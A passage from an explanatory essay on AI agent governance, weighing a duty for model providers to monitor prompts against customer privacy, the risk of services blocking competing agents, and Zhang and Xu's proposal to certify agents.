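A legal duty to stop every agent they should have noticed would also give model providers a reason to read more of their customers' prompts and keep them for longer. To recognise the jar flood, the provider would have to compare thousands of ordinary orders and know something about the shop's business. Even monitoring within a company can have large gaps. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

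Catching faulty orders does not seem to justify a general duty for model providers to inspect all prompts, because companies put confidential plans, medical details and private messages in them. A duty to act only after a specific report would be less intrusive. It would miss harm that nobody has reported, which matters because the provider's main advantage is that it can see patterns across customers. Providers could still look for clear signs of a serious attack, as they already do.

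Finally, an affected service might use safety as an excuse to block a competitor. Suppose the wholesaler starts selling its own ordering agent and then refuses the keys of every shop that uses another company's. Some of those agents may have sent too many orders, so the shops could not easily tell whether the wholesaler was protecting its system or its new product. If platforms had to halt agents at the wholesaler's request, it could interrupt a competitor's agents everywhere, not only on its own system.

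Zhang and Xu compare three ways to deal with this conflict. If the service can refuse any agent, customers and agent companies have less reason to invest in automation that it might later block. If customers can use any agent, some of the risk falls on the service and on other people. They prefer the third, which is to protect agents that pass a certification covering their security, logs, limits and whether customers can revoke their access. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning but do not estimate the effects in any real market.

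Under their scheme, the service could still suspend a certified agent immediately in an emergency. It would have to record a technical reason and set a time limit on the suspension, and the agent's provider could fix the fault or appeal. These conditions would not slow the wholesaler down on Saturday night, because it could refuse the key first and explain afterwards. Where the service competes with agent companies, Zhang and Xu would leave certification to independent auditors under public oversight, since a service that certified its competitors could fail them to protect its own business. But the service could still refuse uncertified agents, so a small agent service that could not afford the audit might still lose its customers to the wholesaler.
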